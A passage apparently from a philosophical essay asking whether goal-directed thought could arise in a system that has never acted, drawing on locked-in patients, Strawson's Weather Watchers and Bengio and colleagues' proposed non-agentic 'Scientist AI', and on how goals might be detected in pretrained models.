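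The clinical cases can therefore help show whether goal-directed thought survives the loss of action, but not whether it can arise in a system that has never acted. Such a system might develop goals even if every patient in CLIS eventually lost theirs. If every patient kept their goals, the reason could be their earlier lives or their bodies, neither of which a pretrained model has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without having goals of its own, and the CLIS cases are not evidence for or against that proposal.

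Researchers could look for goals in models that have only been pretrained. But most text is about people who want things, so a model could imitate goal-directed thought without having any goals. A predictor that learned only from measurements of temperature, wind and air pressure would avoid this problem, and would be a little like one of Strawson's Weather Watchers. Researchers would first have to agree, though, on what would count as evidence that it wanted a particular kind of weather.
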